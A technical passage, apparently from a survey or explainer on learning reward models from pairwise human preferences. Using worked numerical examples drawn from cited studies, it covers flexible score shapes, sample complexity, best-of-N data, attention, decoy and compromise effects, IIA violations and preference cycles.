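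Another way to get a flexible score is to keep the weighted sum but learn some of the features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 licensed drivers which of two simulated car trajectories they preferred. They began with four hand-coded features, for staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions, and added a fifth that a small neural network computed from the car's state. For each driver, they trained the network on 70 answers, used 30 more to pick the best of 40 training runs, and tested the result on another 75. The fifth feature raised accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best.

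The network had about 600 parameters, many more than the 70 answers it learned from. Selection on further answers helped keep it from fitting noise. The hand-coded features also helped a lot. For example, on a three-lane road, a driver who likes to be in the centre of a lane has a preference with three peaks over sideways position. Katz and colleagues had already recoded position as distance from the nearest lane centre, which makes the preference monotone, so the network didn't have to learn the three peaks from comparisons.

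The choice of inputs limited what the network could learn. The network received the distance between the two cars but not which was ahead, so for the first driver it gave the same value to positions in front of the other car and behind it. After Katz and colleagues added an input for this, the new feature showed that the driver preferred to be in front.

Reward models for chatbots take nearly all their features from a pretrained language model. In the simplest version, the developer leaves the language model unchanged and fits only a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. If no weighted sum of those numbers dips at 200 words, the reward model can't learn a dip there from any number of comparisons.

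### How many comparisons a flexible score needs

For a weighted sum with d weights, the average squared error in the score gaps is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the constant is about 4 if the options are nearly tied and larger otherwise. The same holds for splines, where d is the total number of pieces. Four features with five pieces each give 20 unknowns, so a developer needs about 900 comparisons to reduce the typical error in a score gap to 0.3.

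Deep networks need more comparisons if smoothness is the only other assumption. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* proves that, with a suitable network and adequate coverage of the options, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−β/(d + 2β)), ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of inputs, and β measures smoothness (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives). Halving this bound takes 2^(2 + d/β) times as many comparisons.

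| Score to be learned | Factor by which comparisons must grow to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, any number of features | 2 |
| Smooth function of 1 input (β = 2) | 6 |
| Smooth function of 4 inputs (β = 2) | 16 |
| Smooth function of 10 inputs (β = 2) | 128 |
| Smooth function of 100 inputs (β = 2) | about 4.5 quadrillion |

The guarantee in the last four rows covers even the hardest smooth functions, so a network can do much better on a particular one. In one of the paper's simulations, the true reward rose and fell like a sine wave in a combination of ten inputs. With 16,384 training comparisons, a wide range of network sizes came close to the best performance, though the largest networks did worse. Still, smoothness alone can't explain how a reward model learns from embeddings with thousands of numbers, so pretraining has to supply features in which the preference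 is already simple.

Sparsity further reduces the number of comparisons needed. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that only k of the d weights are nonzero, without assuming which. The best achievable squared error is then proportional to k·log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. With 2,048 features of which 100 matter, that is about a seventh as large, ignoring constants. The method proven to reach this rate searches through all sets of k features, which is impractical with thousands of features. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights comes close to this rate, as long as the features aren't too strongly correlated.

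Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on a small language model with an embedding of 2,048 numbers, training only the final weighted sum on between 800 and 3,200 comparisons. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%, but by only 0.9% when they retrained the whole network. On one dataset, the fitted score used about 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200. They weakened the penalty as the data grew, so these shares don't measure how many features people care about.

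All of these results treat the reward as bounded, with good reason. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that the number of comparisons needed under the Bradley-Terry model can grow exponentially with the largest reward. If one reply is 8 points better than another, the worse one wins about once in 3,000 comparisons. If it is 9 points better, the worse one wins about once in 8,000, so a few hundred comparisons can't distinguish an 8-point gap from a 9-point gap.

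### Fitting one peak to a person with two

Learning a reward with no assumed shape takes more data, so it matters how much error a wrong assumption would cause. For example, a person might want either a quick answer or a full explanation, with true scores of 2 for 50 words, 0 for 200 and 1 for 800. They would choose 50 words over 200 with probability 0.88, 50 over 800 with probability 0.73, and 800 over 200 with probability 0.73.

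A single-peaked score can't rank 200 words below both 50 and 800 words. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting single-peaked score gives 200 and 800 words the same value and puts 50 words 1.42 points higher. The model then predicts that 800 words beat 200 with probability 0.50 instead of 0.73. Its accuracy is 70%, while the true scores reach 78%. The fitted score is monotone, so allowing a peak gives no improvement over requiring a monotone score.

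This fit still identifies the best length. But when 50 words is not an option, perhaps because the task needs more detail, the fit gives the system no basis for choosing 800 words over 200, the length the person likes least.

The fitted model can get even the best length wrong if the mix of pairs changes. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the fit minimises a divergence averaged over the pairs in the data. A wrong model can therefore make large errors on rare pairs while barely raising the average. The best single-peaked fits for the person with two peaks are as follows.

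| Share of 50 v 200 | Share of 50 v 800 | Share of 200 v 800 | Fitted scores for 50, 200 and 800 words | Best length according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.42, 0, 0 | 50 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.85, 0, 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0, 0, 0.75 | 800 |

The person's preferences are the same in all three rows. In the last row, the likelihood is highest when the model fits the common 200-versus-800 pair well and gives 50 and 200 words the same score, although the person prefers 50 to 200 by a wide margin. A system trained on this score writes 800 words, but the person would choose 50 over 800 nearly three times out of four. The switch occurs once the 200-versus-800 pair makes up slightly more than three-quarters of the data. The mix in the last row would arise if one reply in 17 had 50 words, the rest were evenly split between 200 and 800, and the developer paired replies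 of different lengths at random.

Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct the error. A model with a separate score for each length would converge to gaps that match 2, 0 and 1 under all three mixes. When a model can represent the true probabilities, the weights affect how fast the fit converges but not what it converges to.

### Best-of-N data

Developers often don't sample pairs at random. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with one of the others as the rejected reply. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what score such data produce if the judge always picks the truly best reply.

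They first analyse a simplified case in which the rejected reply is a fresh draw from the same language model. Let F(y) be the share of the language model's replies that are no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that are strictly worse. The best of N replies is y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, and the fitted score of y is the logarithm of the ratio of this probability to the probability that the language model writes y in a single draw. The fitted score always ranks replies correctly, but the gaps between scores depend on N and on what the language model tends to write, not on how strongly anyone prefers one reply to another. For the person with two peaks, the formula gives these gaps.

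| Source of the data | Gap between 50 and 800 words | Gap between 800 and 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 1 | 1 |
| N = 2, all lengths equally common | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| N = 8, all lengths equally common | 3.21 | 5.54 |
| N = 2, 10% of replies have 50 words, 45% each of the others | 0.34 | 1.10 |

That matters if the developer weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, but not if the system only needs to find the best reply.

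In practice, developers take the rejected reply from the same N candidates, either at random or by picking the worst. The chosen reply is then better than the rejected one in every pair, so the fitted gaps grow without limit unless the developer bounds the scores. The Bradley-Terry model generally doesn't fit such data exactly, but the results approach those of the simplified case as N increases.

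A large N also makes some comparisons rare. With eight candidates and three equally common lengths (50, 200 and 800 words), fewer than 4% of candidate sets contain no 50-word reply, and only those sets can produce a comparison between 200 and 800 words. The data would contain very little direct evidence that the person likes the middle length least.

This loss must be weighed against the larger gaps, which are easier to learn. In synthetic tests of the simplified case, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, and a larger N never gave lower accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback test pairs depended less on the missing comparisons.

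### Good predictions and a bad choice

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts new choices, but the system then uses it to find the option with the highest score. A model that predicts choices well may still give the wrong option the highest score. Bıyık and colleagues measured both prediction and the choice of the best option. Ten people taught a robot to play a form of mini-golf with eight targets, which each person had scored from 2 to 9. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, which were all the robot could vary. A linear score is highest at a corner of the range of possible shots, so it can't be highest for a target near the middle. Each method received 15 answers per person.

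| Model | Choice of questions | Accuracy on new choices | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Most informative | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 0.74 | 6.9 |

The first two models predicted choices equally well, yet people rated the linear model's shots much lower. With ten people and five test questions each, the figures are imprecise, but the reason for the difference is clear. A linear score can rank most pairs of shots correctly by learning, say, that harder is usually better, but its highest point is still at an extreme, whatever the person's favourite target is.

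The loss from choosing the top-scoring option is at most the size of the score's error on that option plus the size of its error on the truly best one. Errors on the other options don't affect this bound, though they make up most of the average error. Suppose a score is exact for 99% of replies and 3 points too high for the other 1%. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one reply of each kind, so accuracy on pairs falls by at most two percentage points. But if a system writes 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is overrated.

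*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* models this problem by assuming that the reward model is accurate only on replies that the original language model typically writes, because the reward model was trained on those replies. The problem is smaller when people prefer the best option by a wide margin, since a moderate error then doesn't change which option ranks first. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* proves a better bound on the loss for that case.

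A model can make these mistakes without a wrong shape constraint. Suppose the person with two peaks has compared only 50 words with 800, and preferred 50. In a Gaussian process whose correlations depend only on distance in log length, 200 words is equally correlated with both, so its estimated score is halfway between theirs. The model therefore ranks 200 words above 800, the same kind of mistake the single-peaked score makes. Far enough beyond 800 words, the estimate returns to the average it started from, which is higher than the estimate for 800. A system that searches for the highest score among very long replies could therefore choose lengths that nobody has judged.

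A few questions about 200 words would correct the Gaussian process but not the single-peaked score. Until then, the Gaussian process's uncertainty about 200 words stays as high as it was before the first question, so a developer can see where data are missing. A standard reward network returns only a number, so a developer can't tell a guess from a well-supported estimate.

### When a shape assumption is worth making

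A constraint helps when it removes more error from noise than it adds by being wrong. Suppose a person compares replies of 16 lengths. A separate score for each length has 15 unknown gaps, while a quadratic has two unknowns. By the 4d/n rule, the quadratic removes about 52/n of squared error. If its shape is typically wrong by δ points per gap, it adds δ². The quadratic therefore helps when n is below about 52/δ².

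| Typical error from the quadratic's shape | Comparisons per person beyond which separate scores are better |
|---|---|
| None | never |
| 0.1 points | about 5,200 |
| 0.3 points | about 580 |
| 1 point | about 50 |

The figures are rough, especially in the last row, because the rule assumes many answers and nearly tied options. But they show why a nearly correct assumption can remain useful even as the number of answers grows. Participants in the kidney studies gave between 330 and 383 answers each on average. With that many answers to a problem of this size, the quadratic would be better if its typical error were below about 0.4 points.

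Unlike a quadratic, a purely monotone or single-peaked constraint rules out certain fits without fixing the number of unknowns. A correct constraint helps most when there are few answers. With enough answers, the fitted score would have the right shape anyway, so the constraint stops making a difference. This is consistent with the result for the simulated kidney deciders, where a correct monotone constraint added about one percentage point with 700 training answers.

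A badly wrong constraint stops helping after very few comparisons. For the person with two peaks, the single-peaked fit to equally common pairs has a typical gap error of about 0.7 points. It has one fewer unknown than the free fit, but by a similar calculation, that advantage is gone after about a dozen comparisons. More data doesn't shrink the error from a wrong form. In the synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, data that violated the Bradley-Terry model added between 0.03 and 0.04 to the average error in predicted probabilities, whether there were 128 comparisons or 131,072.

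These calculations measure average error, so they make a constraint look better than it is if the system will optimise the score. In the mini-golf study, the linear assumption already produced poor shots after 15 answers.

A developer doesn't have to choose between the linear and Gaussian process forms in advance. Bıyık and colleagues propose keeping a probability for each and choosing questions with both in mind, though they didn't test this. A single suspected dip is even easier to check. For the person with two peaks, 11 answers about 200 versus 800 words again give the right majority about 95% of the time, and the preference for 50 words over 200 is clearer still. If 800 words were only 0.1 points better than 200, the same reliability would take about 1,100 answers, but the person would then lose at most 0.1 points from a model that scores the two lengths equally. The dips that take too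 many answers to detect are therefore mostly too shallow to matter, as long as the developer has asked about the lengths where they occur.

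## Preferences that depend on other features or on the alternative shown

A more flexible curve for reply length fixes only errors in the curve's shape. It still assigns 800 words the same value regardless of the question, the rest of the reply and the other reply on the screen. People's choices often depend on these factors. A richer score can include other properties of the option or the prompt. To account for the influence of the other options on the screen, the developer has to change how scores are linked to choices or stop giving each option a single score.

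### How people explained their choices between patients

The "none or any" rule for dependents came from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants said which features of a patient should count, then chose between two patients three times and explained each choice.

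For the first pair, the interviewers set two features the participant had called relevant against each other. For example, one patient might have 3 dependents and 1 year on the waiting list, and the other no dependents and 7 years. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs, which came from an earlier study where many people had changed their answers from one occasion to another. Patient A got 14 of the 20 votes in one of these pairs and 12 in the other.

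Ten participants described thresholds or other non-linear treatments of a feature. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients survive 5 to 10 years on dialysis on average. Two said child dependents matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young enough for that to be likely. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small. Another looked at years of life first, and at dependents only if the patients were close on years of life. Four gave each patient points for their advantages.

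Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify here, and they count thresholds as violations of additivity. A threshold on the difference between two patients does violate additivity, but an additive score can represent a threshold on one patient's value as a jump.

| Rule | Can a linear score represent it? | Can an additive score? | Can any single score? |
|---|---|---|---|
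| One dependent counts as much as several | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting time counts only from five years on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dependents count only if the patient is young | No | No | Yes |
| Small differences in waiting time don't count | No | No | No |
| Years of life decide, and dependents only if the years are close | No | No | No |
| The patient who is better on more features wins | No | No | No |

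No score can represent the fourth rule. Suppose a person treats waits of 3 and 5 years as equal, and also waits of 5 and 7 years. Any score that reproduces this must be the same for 3 and 7 years, but the person may well think that a four-year difference matters. The last rule is a problem only when features have three or more levels, as with the simulated decider DM5.

This evidence comes from twenty people describing choices that were designed to be hard. Four of them changed their minds during the interview, and some confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Many also said that weighting the features came closest to what they did, although they couldn't give exact weights. In experiments by Cousins and colleagues, a linear score predicted real participants' choices about as well as a more flexible model. So people may sincerely describe a conditional rule that affects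 few of their choices.

### When one feature changes the value of another

An additive score implies that having dependents adds the same amount to every patient's score. A developer can test this by asking people to choose between two young patients who differ only in whether they have dependents, and then between two old patients who differ in the same way. If the score is additive, the choice probability should be the same for both pairs.

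Suppose a person values having dependents at 2 points for a young patient and 0 for an old one, and values an extra decade of life at 1 point for everyone. When two patients differ only in having dependents, the person chooses the one with dependents with probability 0.88 if both are young and 0.50 if both are old. An additive score fitted to equal numbers of these pairs predicts 0.69 for both, which makes dependents worth 0.80 points. Separate pairs that differ by one decade of life give the correct value of 1 point. The fitted score is therefore higher for a young patient with an extra decade than for a young patient with dependents, although the person would choose the patient with dependents, by 2 points to 1.

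Using a joint function of age and dependents would help, unlike collecting more answers to the same questions. Each patient still gets a single score, so adding an input to the relevant part of that score is enough.

Allowing features to interact adds unknowns. For the Study One patients, who have four features with three values each, an additive score has 8 unknowns, and each of the six possible interactions between two features adds 4 more. The table uses the rough 4d/n rule from the previous section.

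| Score for Study One patients | Unknowns | Answers for a typical gap error of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8 | about 360 |
| Additive plus one interaction | 12 | about 530 |
| Additive plus all six interactions | 32 | about 1,400 |
| Separate score for each of the 81 patients | 80 | about 3,600 |

The roughly 383 answers from each participant are enough to fit the additive score at this precision, but not to fit even one interaction. A developer who has to find out which interaction matters needs still more answers. The conditional additive models of Cousins and colleagues limit the number of extra answers needed by letting only one feature change the curves of the others.

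### A second peak from a missing feature

An interaction can also make a simple preference look complicated. Suppose that in half of the comparisons users want a quick fact, so a shorter reply is always better, and in the other half they want an explanation, so a longer reply is always better. Suppose also that the developer records only word counts.

| | 50 words | 200 words | 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|
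| Score when the user wants a quick fact | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Score when the user wants an explanation | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Score fitted without knowing the purpose | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the combined data, 50 words and 800 words each beat 200 with probability 0.575, the average of 0.88 and 0.27, and they win equally often against each other. The fitted score reproduces all three probabilities exactly. It is multi-peaked, with a dip at 200 words, although the preference is monotone for each purpose. Single-peaked preferences can produce the same pattern if the best lengths for the two purposes are far enough apart.

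Using a curve with no assumed shape doesn't solve the problem, although a developer who sees the dip might think it does. A system trained on that curve will write 50 or 800 words whatever the purpose, and half of its replies will have the worst of the three lengths. Its average true score is 1.5, compared with 3 for a system that takes the purpose into account. A separate monotone curve for each purpose would be simpler and work better.

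Repeated questions can reveal this problem despite the perfect fit. If someone compares 50 and 200 words twice for the same purpose, the two answers agree about 70% of the time, while the fitted score predicts 51%. Agreement well above the prediction suggests that the inputs are missing something stable that affects the choices.

Even a reward model that takes the prompt as input can't learn this interaction if the same prompt could come from a student who wants an explanation or an expert who wants one number. In that case, the developer has to record the user's purpose or have the system ask for it.

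### When people compare only the differences that stand out

Some rules that participants described in the interviews depended on both patients. One participant said that waiting time mattered more in the third pair than in the second because the patients were closer in other respects. That weight depends on how the two patients compare, so an interaction between features in a single patient's score can't represent it.

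Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose a model for such cases. They assume that a person who looks at two options uses only the features that stand out, while a person who could rank all the options at once would use every feature. For options x and y, the model is

P(x chosen over y) = σ( Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ) ), where the sum includes only the salient features.

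In the main version of the model, the salient features are the t features on which the two options differ most. An option's true score is still the weighted sum of all its features.

Suppose one reply is 3 points friendlier than another, and the other is 2 points more accurate. If a point of friendliness is worth 0.5 and a point of accuracy is worth 2, the accurate reply is better by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. But if the person notices only the largest difference, they choose the friendly reply with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82. An ordinary linear model fitted to many such answers would give accuracy very little weight. Bower and Balzano instead set the difference in accuracy to zero for this pair, so the answers affect only the weight of friendliness. The rest of the fitting is ordinary logistic regression.

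With enough comparisons, this recovers the weights and therefore the full ranking, including options nobody has compared. But the developer must know the features and the rule that selects them. The scale of each feature also matters, because measuring accuracy in smaller units makes the differences numerically larger and so changes which feature stands out.

Each feature must also be salient in some of the pairs. If accuracy is never salient, its weight has no effect on any answer. In the extreme case where each choice depends on only one feature, Bower and Balzano's bound on the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of features, even if all features are salient equally often. The bound is larger if some feature is rarely salient.

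They tested the model on judgements of how compact American legislative districts look. The training data were 5,150 comparisons covering 94 pairs of districts, with 27 features for each district. They then used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones, to measure how well the fitted ranking agreed with individuals' rankings of longer lists. Over seven sets of rankings, the salient-feature model averaged 0.35, a small neural network 0.28 and the ordinary linear model 0.21. The salient-feature model beat the linear one on six of the seven.

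That is a clear gain, but it doesn't prove that people looked only at salient features. The salient-feature model had an extra setting, the number of features to use, which Bower and Balzano tuned on other rankings. Using fewer features may also help simply because 94 pairs is little data for 27 features.

The model did not outperform the linear model on comparisons of shoes. Its accuracy was 56% to 78%, while the linear model's was 58% to 80%. Respondents judged which of two shoes was, for instance, more pointed or more comfortable. Salience may have mattered less because they already knew what to look at. The shoe data contained no full rankings, so the test measured only how well the models predicted pairwise comparisons.

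If Bower and Balzano are right to assume that the full weighted sum is a person's true preference, the single score can stay, because only the rule linking it to choices has to take both options into account. However, some people may endorse a rule like "small differences in waiting time don't count" after careful thought. Correcting their choices towards the weighted sum would be a mistake, because it isn't their true preference. The choices look the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask people whether they endorse the rule.

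### Attention that varies from pair to pair

A developer often doesn't know which differences people noticed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes this with one multiplier per pair. Let Δ be the difference between the scores that a person would give two replies after careful thought. The logarithm of the odds that they choose the first reply is

η + βΔ.

The multiplier β is small when the difference is hard to notice, for example when one reply contains a subtle error. The term η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as a habit of choosing the reply on the left. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where β is 1 and η is 0 for every pair.

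If two replies each win half the time, they may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that people miss. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two replies equal scores in both cases. This can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In the paper's example, the correct scores for replies A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, there are no habits, and people compare the three pairs equally often.

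| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Probability that the better reply wins | Same probability in the Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because people easily notice that it is better than C, while A's advantages are hard to see. Removing a shape assumption can't correct the ranking, because each reply already has its own free score. Varying attention can also produce cycles.

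If attention and habits are both unknown, choices alone can't determine the scores. For any scores and any multipliers, some values of η reproduce every probability in the table, so even scores that rank C first would fit. If the developer can rule out habits, the majorities give the right order within each pair, but not the sizes of the gaps. With different multipliers, scores of 20, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0.

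Even when the developer knows how low attention is, halving it requires as many extra answers as halving the true gap. It may be more efficient to raise attention, for example by giving people a list of the factual differences between two replies before they choose.

The paper also suggests recording how long people take and where they look. Its evidence comes from an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may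 look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

This shows that response times contain information that choices lack, but not that they can distinguish equally good replies from replies with a hidden difference in quality. Someone who misses a subtle error may take as long as someone who correctly sees a tie, or may decide quickly because one reply is better written. A direct test would use replies with planted errors of known severity, some obvious and some hard to find. For now, a developer can keep a single score as the target but can't assume that the choices are enough to identify it.

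### Attraction and compromise

The alternatives can also change how appealing an option seems even when the person notices everything. An inferior option can make a similar but better one more attractive, which researchers call the attraction or decoy effect. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more attractive when new alternatives make it the middle option.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects as additions to an option's score. The score is the option's own value plus a term for each other option in the set, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy adds a positive term to the score of the option that dominates it, and a pair of extremes adds one to the score of the option between them.

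Suppose a judge rates replies on detail and clarity. Reply A is rated 8 for detail and 4 for clarity, reply B is rated 6 on both, and people choosing between the two pick each half the time. Reply C is rated 4 and 8, so adding it puts B in the middle. Reply D is rated 7 and 3, which is worse than A on both counts but still more detailed than B. Assume that A, B and C have equal values of their own and that D's is 3 points lower. Assume also that including D as a decoy adds 0.5 to A's score, and that including both extremes, A and C, adds 0.7 to B's.

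| Replies shown | Shares with fixed scores | Shares with the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, B 50% |
| A, B, D (attraction) | A 49%, B 49%, D 2% | A 61%, B 37%, D 2% |
| A, B, C (compromise) | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 25%, B 50%, C 25% |

With fixed scores, adding a reply can only lower the other replies' shares of choices. In the second row, adding a reply that almost nobody picks raises A's share from 50% to 61%.

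It is less clear how often real choices look like this. Zhang and colleagues treat both effects as well documented and cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found that the attraction effect typically appeared when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually didn't when people tasted the product or saw its quality in a photograph. People read chatbot replies as text, not as tables of ratings, so the effect may be weak there. The study doesn't settle how often the compromise effect occurs in real choices.

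A developer who shows people only two replies at a time keeps the attraction and compromise effects out of the data, but can't learn whether they exist. Detecting the attraction effect requires comparing A's share relative to B with and without D also shown, and detecting the compromise effect requires the same comparison with and without C.

Rankings and best-of-N choices do contain effects from a third option. Suppose people pick the best of A, B and D, and the developer records the chosen reply as preferred to each of the others. A then beats B in 62% of their recorded pairs, and the reward model scores A half a point higher. When shown only A and B, the same people choose each half the time. In their earlier analysis of best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues assumed a judge who always picks the truly best reply, which excludes such effects.

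The district data contain both isolated pairs and longer rankings. Bower and Balzano found that for four of the 20 pairs that appeared in both, the majority favoured one district when the pair was shown alone and the other in the rankings. They attribute this to salience, though the presence of other districts could also have changed people's judgements.

To model these effects, the developer has to let an option's score depend on the set it appears in. In an example from *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019), options a and b score 1.1 and 0.8 when the third option is c, but 0.7 and 0.9 when it is d. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the third option.

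A model that takes the set of options shown as an extra input no longer gives each option a single score. It also needs much more data. With 16 options and no features, there are 240 possible terms for the effect of one option on another and 1,680 for the effect of a pair on a third option, compared with 15 score differences when scores are fixed. Neural networks such as DeepHalo reduce the number of terms to estimate separately by computing them from features.

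Training a system to raise a reward also requires an assumption about which set of options the user will see. If users will see a single reply, isolated pairs are probably the better guide, because no decoy will be present. If a writing assistant shows three drafts, the developer may want to choose them together, and the relevant score for each draft is then its score within that set.

### Near-duplicates among the options

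Under Luce's axiom, more commonly called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding a new option doesn't change the odds between two existing ones.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences between texts violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because many texts mean nearly the same thing. Suppose half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices when they are the only options. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with half and split the other half between the two words for cats. A model that satisfies IIA and gives all three words the same fixed score predicts a third for each.

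This can make a reward model favour the less popular kind of reply. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, every query used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one the other 70%.

When each query contained one concise answer and one informative answer, the fitted reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. With three informative answers and one concise answer per query, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the concise answers higher.

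The three informative answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the concise answer gets 30%. The model scores individual answers, so it scores the concise one higher by log(0.30/0.233), or 0.25 points. With two informative answers, each would get 35% and still rank above the concise one. The ranking reverses once the number of near-duplicate informative answers exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

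The violation in this example comes from combining people, or simulated people, who want different things. None of them changes their mind because of the other options. One person who wants a concise answer on 30% of occasions would produce the same data. Adding an input that records what the person wants would therefore repair the score, but it would not do so for attraction or compromise effects.

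Ordinary pairwise reward modelling mostly avoids the problem, because there is no third reply to split the votes. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" there. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods can fail when people choose from three or more replies. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows that the failure can happen in a realistic model, but not how often it does.

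Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice from a longer list into several pairs might be more robust. In their own example, the obvious way of doing this, pairing the chosen answer with each rejected one, doesn't help. Over 100 queries, the concise answer is chosen 30 times, each time over three informative answers, so it wins 90 pairs. It loses only 70, one for each time an informative answer is chosen. The fitted gap is log(90/70), the same 0.25 points in favour of the concise answer.

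Pairing the chosen answer with one random rejected answer gives the same ratio, so best-of-N data can contain this error too. Full rankings avoid the error in this example because each person who wants information ranks all three informative answers above the concise one, so informative answers win 70% of their pairs against the concise answer. Showing people two answers at a time also gives 70%.

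Two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail even with ordinary pairs because they use the language model's probability of writing a reply as the reply's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another, and inclusive learning fits these choices exactly. Each wording of the first idea must then be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If both ideas have 10 wordings, the model expresses the popular one 60% of the time. If the less popular idea has 100 wordings, the model expresses the popular one only 13% of the time. Longer messages usually have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour longer replies even when most people prefer the shorter idea. A reward model avoids this error because its score for a reply doesn't depend on how many ways there are to write it.

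## Inconsistent choices and preference cycles

A score with several peaks can fit someone who has several favourite reply lengths, but no score can fit preferences that form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers a 200-word reply to a 50-word one, an 800-word reply to the 200-word one, and the 50-word reply to the 800-word one. A score that matches the first two choices must rank 800 words above 50, so it gets the third wrong. Adding more peaks doesn't help, because the score still gives each length only one value.

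*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which reply A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To match a probability of two-thirds, a Bradley-Terry model needs a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, between the two replies' scores. The three gaps would have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any loop of scores add up to zero. If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts new choices no better than a coin flip. Always picking the usual winner of each pair would be right 67% of the time.

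Describing the replies in more detail doesn't help either. In the example, the replies have two yes-or-no features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third replies equal scores. A model that uses both can tell all three replies apart, but its best fit still gives them equal scores. Dong and colleagues study the pooled choices of many people, which can form a cycle even if no individual's choices do, but the arithmetic is the same for one person.

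### Telling a cycle from noise

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so a definition of a cycle has to refer to probabilities. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, list three standard conditions for transitivity. Each applies when a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time.

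- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** a beats c at least half the time.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** a beats c at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** a beats c at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities.

| a beats b | b beats c | a beats c | Strongest condition that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Strong |
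| 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 | Moderate |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 | Weak |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.40 | None |

The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because the score gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. The weak condition is enough for a consistent ranking, so only the last row contains a cycle. In the second and third rows a ranking exists, but no Bradley-Terry scores can match all three probabilities. The fitted order can also be wrong, as in the earlier example of limited attention, where the probabilities satisfy the moderate condition but the fit ranked B above the better reply, A.

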